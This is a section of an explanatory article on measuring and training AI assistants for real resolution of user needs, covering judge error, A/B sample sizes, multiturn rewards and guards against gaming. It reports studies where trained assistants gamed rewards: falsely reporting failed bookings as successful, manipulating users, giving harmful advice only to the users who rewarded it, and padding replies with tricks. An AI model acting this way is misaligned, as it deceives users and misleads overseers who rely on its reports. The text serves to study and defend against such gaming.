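More skilled raters can also help. OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem with the GPT-4o update that the trial with users had not revealed. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the smaller model's working fixes for planted errors 81% of the time, while the smaller model chose them 68% of the time when judging its own revisions. But a stronger judge may lose its advantage if the assistant it judges also improves, because the two may then fail on the same problems.

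Some failures would remain because the necessary information is not in the conversation or in any reference work. Only the tenant can say where the flat is, and only users can show whether they can apply an answer. But when the assistant has simply agreed with a false belief, asking the user is not enough, and the rater needs independent evidence about the belief.

An evaluator can test how much extra information helps raters by giving them the full transcript and a reliable source, then having them score the same 1,000 conversations again. Suppose they now give low ratings to 90 of the 180 failures they had missed, but also to 40 of the 520 resolved conversations they had rated highly. Their specificity would rise from 55% to 78%, while their sensitivity would fall from 87% to 80%. Reading the other 90 failures would then show which causes the extra information did not address.

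## Using a resolution measure to compare and train assistants

A developer who can measure resolution can use the measure to choose between two assistants or to train one. Choosing is easier because even a rough measure can show which assistant resolves more needs, if its errors affect both equally. Training, however, can raise an assistant's score on a faulty measure without making it resolve more needs.

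### A randomised test

A developer can test whether a new version of its assistant resolves more needs than the current one by running a randomised test, often called an A/B test. Software assigns each user at random to one of the two versions over the same period, and the two groups of users are called arms. Comparing this month's resolution rate with last month's would mix the effect of the new version with changes in who is asking and what they ask.

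The developer should randomise users, not conversations. If the tenant from Glasgow got a poor answer on Monday and asked again in a new thread on Thursday, randomising by conversation could send the second attempt to the other version. That version's score could then rise because the tenant understood the need better by Thursday, or fall because the tenant was irritated. The simplest plan is to count one need per user, the first one raised after the test begins, and to follow it across threads. The developer has to keep everyone assigned to a version in the count, including people who leave without saying anything, because otherwise a version that drives dissatisfied users away would look better than it is.

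Most improvements are small, so the test needs a lot of users. If p₁ and p₂ are the resolution rates of the two versions, the number needed in each arm is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good versions will appear to differ in one test out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of the size in the formula. To detect a rise from 60% to 62% with perfect labels, the developer needs

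n = 7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 0.02² = 7.84 × 0.4756 / 0.0004 ≈ 9,300 conversations per arm.

Now suppose that an LLM judge supplies the labels, with the sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.6 from the earlier example. The shares it labels "resolved" are

current version: 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 70%

new version: 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.38 = 71%

The judge's errors have halved the visible difference, and the formula divides by the square of that difference:

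n = 7.84 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.71 × 0.29) / 0.01² = 7.84 × 0.4159 / 0.0001 ≈ 32,600 conversations per arm.

Correcting the two rates for the judge's errors doesn't reduce the number of conversations needed, because the correction doubles the margin of error along with the difference. A better judge, with a specificity of 0.9, would reduce it to about 14,800 per arm.

A developer with too few users can count several needs from each, but outcomes from the same user tend to be similar. If each user contributes three needs and their outcomes correlate at 0.2, the adjustment for correlated ratings described earlier multiplies the required sample by 1.4. Each arm then needs about 45,600 conversations from 15,200 users.

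### When the judge favours one version

These calculations assume that the judge makes the same errors with both versions. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested that assumption on coding agents, where software tests can check the work, and on two customer-service agents from τ-bench. Every judge's error rates differed between agents, even on the same tasks with the same outcomes. One judge reversed a nine-point gap between the customer-service agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the database check did not cover. The judges accepted more of a coding agent's failed work when the agent was more capable.

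That pattern would exaggerate progress. Suppose both versions resolve 60% of needs, but the new version's failures are slightly more convincing, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.6 to 0.55. The judge would label 70% of the current version's needs "resolved" and 72% of the new version's (0.9 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.40). If the developer corrected both rates with the current version's error rates, the false two-point gain would grow to four. In Li's coding data, reusing the old version's error rates this way raised the average comparison error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. A larger test would not remove this error and would make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

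As with comparisons between topics, the remedy is to check a random sample from each arm. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an example in which four groups did not really differ, but an analysis of the judge's scores found a difference every time. After a correction that used 30 human ratings per group, the analysis found false differences 5% of the time, the rate the significance level allows.

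Preventing false alarms is easier than confirming a small gain. If experts check 500 needs per arm, about 200 in each arm will be unresolved, and the margin of error on the difference in specificity will be nearly 10 points. The experts would probably miss the five-point shift in the example. Li found that, with 80 checked tasks, adding the judge's labels to the experts' narrowed the margin of error on a comparison by only 5%. A developer who wants to prove a two-point gain therefore needs close to the 9,300 accurate labels per arm, while confirming a rise from 60% to 70% takes only about 350. Expert time may be better used on changes that could have a large effect.

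### Rewarding a reply for where it leads

In the earlier example with two policies, scoring each reply alone favoured a direct answer over a clarifying question that would have led to more resolved needs. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, train an assistant on a different quantity, the "multiturn-aware reward". It is the expected value of the whole conversation, given the present reply:

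MR(reply) = E[R*(conversation so far + reply + future turns | goal)]

R* scores a conversation against the user's goal, and E is the average over the ways the conversation might continue. To estimate it, a language model that knows the goal plays the user for the next few turns. The score of each simulated conversation has three parts:

R* = task success − length penalty + judge's rating

Task success is measured by comparing the final answer with a reference solution. The penalty grows with the number of tokens, up to 1, and an LLM judge rates qualities such as interactivity from 0 to 1. Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so the researchers limited the number of future turns they simulated. In their document-writing task, two future turns gave a good balance between computation and benefit.

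Here is how the reward might work if a simulator played the ten tenants from the earlier example, nine in England and one in Scotland. The numbers are invented averages.

| First reply | Task success | Length penalty | Interactivity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the English deadline | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| Asks where the flat is | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Asks something pointless | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.40 |

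The useful question scores highest, but the pointless question also scores higher than the direct answer. Without the interactivity rating, the direct answer would total 0.85, the useful question 0.90 and the pointless question 0.80, so only the useful question would be worth asking. A developer training for resolution should therefore be careful about adding a reward for engagement.

Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real risk. They trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a coding task and then tested it on questions about a text, some of them ambiguous. The model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

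In tests with simulated users, the trained models outperformed the original model prompted to ask questions. The best version raised accuracy in mathematics from 12.5% to 16.5% and the share of programs that passed their tests from 11% to 13%, relative gains of about 32% and 18%.

The researchers also had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the model with the prompt, or the trained model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4% sooner. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the other two rose. Some users of the trained model complained that it asked for information they had already given. This is better evidence than a simulation, but participants judged their own documents, and each conversation had to last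 at least eight turns. The study doesn't show whether the method would help someone who needs a single correct fact, such as a deadline.

Simulated users are also imperfect substitutes for people, so an assistant may learn behavior that works on the simulator but not on people. The approach is still in use, and *MIMESIS* (2026) describes training an agent against a fixed simulator with rewards for completing the task.

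### Learning from comparisons of whole conversations

The multiturn-aware reward needs a reference solution for each goal. Without one, a developer can ask which of two complete conversations is better. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed an early method for this in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. Like Zhang and colleagues, they argued that a rater can't judge a clarifying question without seeing how the conversation continues.

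In one method, the assistant holds two conversations from the same starting point. A model trained on earlier comparisons estimates which one a rater would prefer, and training makes the replies that led to the preferred conversation more likely. The process repeats with the updated assistant. The aim is a policy that raters would prefer at least half the time over any alternative, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

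Shani and colleagues tested the method on simulated lessons, with one language model as the teacher, another as the student, and Google's Gemini supplying the preferences. Gemini preferred the new method's lessons to those of a teacher trained on single replies in 72% of comparisons with a small teacher model and over 90% with a larger one. The single-reply training had used ratings from a model instructed to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation, but this was not enough to match the new method.

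No people took part, and Gemini's instructions emphasised clarity, enthusiasm and encouraging questions. The win rates therefore don't show that students would learn more. The better of two conversations may still leave the user's need unresolved, as with single replies.

Reward models for whole conversations need suitable training data, and most existing comparisons differ only in the final reply. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, generate pairs that differ over several turns:

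1. Take the opening of a real conversation.
2. Have one language model play the user and another play the assistant for up to five more turns. This becomes the better conversation.
3. Run a second version from the same opening. At each turn, the assistant invents a slightly different request and answers that instead. This becomes the worse conversation.
4. Train the reward model to score the better conversation higher.

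The flaw in the worse conversation resembles the tenant's problem, because a good answer about England answers a slightly different question from the tenant's. But the method can train the reward model to detect this flaw only if the conversation says that the flat is in Glasgow. The method also doesn't check whether the better conversation is correct.

The researchers trained a reward model on about 31,000 such pairs and 73,000 ordinary ones, then used it to pick the best of several replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged these conversations better than those selected by a reward model trained on the ordinary pairs alone, but it had also written the new pairs, so the test may partly reward its own preferences. On a standard test that mostly covers single replies, the reward model's accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.2%, which at least suggests that the new pairs did no harm on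 such replies.

Preferences for single turns can be better training data than preferences for whole conversations. *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected both kinds from people, using conversations that mixed text and images. Models trained on the single-turn preferences captured people's judgments better than those trained directly on the whole-conversation preferences. AI judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less often on whole conversations. This may be because a rater has more to weigh up in a long conversation.

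### Learning from outcomes that arrive late

A developer whose assistant has real users can train it on the outcomes of their conversations. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, propose doing this through a series of A/B tests, with no simulator in the training loop. After each test, the developer labels every reply in the log according to how its conversation ended. The developer then trains a model to predict this label from the conversation so far and a candidate reply, and uses it as the reward model for ordinary single-reply training. The developer releases the retrained assistant in the next test and repeats the process.

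The label can give slightly less credit for later success. If each extra turn multiplies the label by 0.9, a direct answer that resolves the need gets 1, and a question that leads to a resolved need one turn later gets 0.9. In the earlier example, the direct answer succeeded 50% of the time and the question led to success 80% of the time. Their expected labels are 0.5 and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the reward model would now score the question higher.

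Jiang and colleagues prove that if the predictions are exact and the new assistant's replies score at least as well as the old one's at every point, the new assistant's conversations will end at least as well overall. In practice, the model can reliably predict outcomes only for replies like those in the log. If the old assistant never asked where a flat was, the log can't show what would have happened if it had, so the developer may have to deliberately try more varied replies. The researchers tested the method only on simulated negotiations. The method also learns from whatever the log records as an outcome, so a company that counts a conversation as resolved when the user leaves silently would train its assistant to make users leave silently.

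Ratings collected after users learn the outcome would avoid some of these mistakes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant using ratings from a language model that played the shopper. The model rated one version straight after the chat and the other after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it bought had the resolution it required. The researchers then tested both versions with 200 people.

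| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

People liked both versions about equally until they found out what they had bought. The version trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. An A/B test using end-of-chat ratings would have found almost no difference between the two. The outcome was easy to simulate because a table listed every product's features. To simulate the tenant's outcome, the developer would need a model that could apply Scottish law.

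Real outcomes may take months to appear, and the developer may learn them for only a few users. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) combines them with more plentiful short-term feedback. The short-term feedback is used to train a small family of policies, and the long-term feedback is used to choose which policy each kind of user gets. For example, a developer could use ordinary ratings to train three versions that ask clarifying questions rarely, sometimes or often, and then use a few hundred checked outcomes to choose between them for legal questions. Choosing from three versions takes much less data than training a policy from scratch. In a numerical example where short-term feedback settles 49 of 50 parameters, the researchers calculate that the method needs about 98% less long-term data.

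They tested the method on five-turn conversations with simulated users such as a child and an expert. The short-term policies put different weights on being helpful and being harmless. Choosing the weights from feedback on the whole conversation worked better than using one setting for everybody, and optimising each reply separately could make the conversation worse. However, the "long-term" feedback came from a language model that judged the conversation after the fifth turn. The method also can't choose a policy that the short-term stage never produced. For example, if all three versions assumed that the tenant lived in England, long-term feedback couldn't correct that assumption.

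### Gaming the measure

Training reinforces whatever behavior raises the reward. When the reward is a measure of resolution, this includes any behavior that raises the measure without resolving more needs, even if nobody intends it.

| What the reward counts | How it can rise without more resolved needs | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Few follow-up messages | Users give up sooner | Contacting a random sample of silent users |
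| A judge's verdict | The assistant ends by confidently announcing that the problem is solved | A database, the law or another outside record |
| Users who say yes | The assistant asks "All sorted now?" right after a pleasing reply | A neutral question some weeks later |
| Chats that no human agent takes over | The assistant responds to each request for a person with another question | Complaints, and repeat contact through any channel |

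*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports several of these behaviours in a simulation. An assistant tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error that the simulated user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the assistant admitted the error. After training on this feedback, the assistant would say that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or try to talk the user out of the trip. A user who was talked out of the trip might drop the request and never find out that the assistant had failed.

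In another setting, only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The assistant learned to recognise these users and give harmful advice only to them. A random audit of 500 conversations would include about ten such users, who would barely affect the average. Using an LLM judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated feedback was cruder than most real feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

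Evidence is mixed on whether an assistant's confident closing message misleads judges. Li cites work by Advani in which such messages misled judges of customer-service agents. But when Li randomly showed or hid a coding agent's final message, seeing it did not make judges accept more failed work on average. Evaluators can test their own judge the same way by removing the assistant's last message from half the transcripts.

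Training on whole conversations does not by itself prevent gaming. In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues reported in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that they had trained a counselling assistant with a reward model learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. When they trained on single replies, the reward rose throughout, but the assistant's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

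They then had the assistant hold conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient. They thought the reward model might detect the repetition once it could see the earlier replies. But the benchmark score again rose and then fell as the reward kept climbing, and the assistant used some of the same tricks, such as packing several questions into one. Each conversation's reward was the average score of its replies, so this did not test training on resolution, but it does show that longer conversations can't make up for a reward that measures the wrong thing.

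Repairing the reward model didn't work either. Baldo and colleagues retrained it with about 15,000 added comparisons that targeted the tricks they had found, but the assistant then found mostly different tricks.

### Guards

Looking for new tricks throughout training helped. Every five steps, a language model read 32 replies with their rewards and wrote a penalty for any bad habit that the reward model seemed to encourage. A judge then subtracted 0.5 from a reply's reward for each penalty that applied. The benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and was still 3.84 near the end of training. A different judge also ranked the two methods in the same order. However, a penalty can cover only behaviour that a person or model can recognise in the transcript.

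A developer can detect more kinds of gaming by tracking several measures that fail for different reasons. Suppose that, after training, the share of needs a judge labels "resolved" rises from 70% to 78%. If the share of customers who come back within 30 days stays at 20%, and accuracy in conversations with a known answer doesn't change either, the assistant has probably just become better at getting the "resolved" label. Two LLM judges would give less protection than one judge and a record of repeat contact, because both judges could accept the same persuasive wrong answer. Reporting the measures separately is also better than adding them up into one reward, because training could raise the combined reward through whichever measure is easiest to game.

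Audits against known answers are particularly useful for catching failures that leave everyone satisfied. The developer could regularly run conversations in which the user leaves out a fact that changes the answer, such as the location of a flat, and reveals it only if the assistant asks. Some cases should need no question, so that an assistant can't pass by questioning everybody, and the developer should replace the cases regularly. Companies that can see real outcomes should also compare the judge's ratings with them. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) reports that a judge rated an AI's sales conversations higher although the AI performed worse. That study was small, and the paper recommends replicating it with at least 200 conversations and verified sales.

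Finally, the developer should keep at least one measure out of training. It has to come from a different source, such as expert checks or a survey several months later. Holding back some conversations is not enough, because an assistant that has learned to get high scores from a judge will get them on new conversations too. If the held-out measure falls while the reward rises, the developer should stop training or go back to an earlier version, as Baldo and colleagues' benchmark would have allowed them to do at the peak.

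Even a held-out measure loses its value if the developer keeps using it to choose between versions. Suppose training produces 20 versions that all resolve 60% of needs, and experts check a separate random sample of 500 conversations from each. By chance, the best-scoring version will appear to resolve about 64% on average, so publishing that figure would overstate its performance by about four percentage points. To get an unbiased estimate, the developer has to choose a version, then measure it again with new users.
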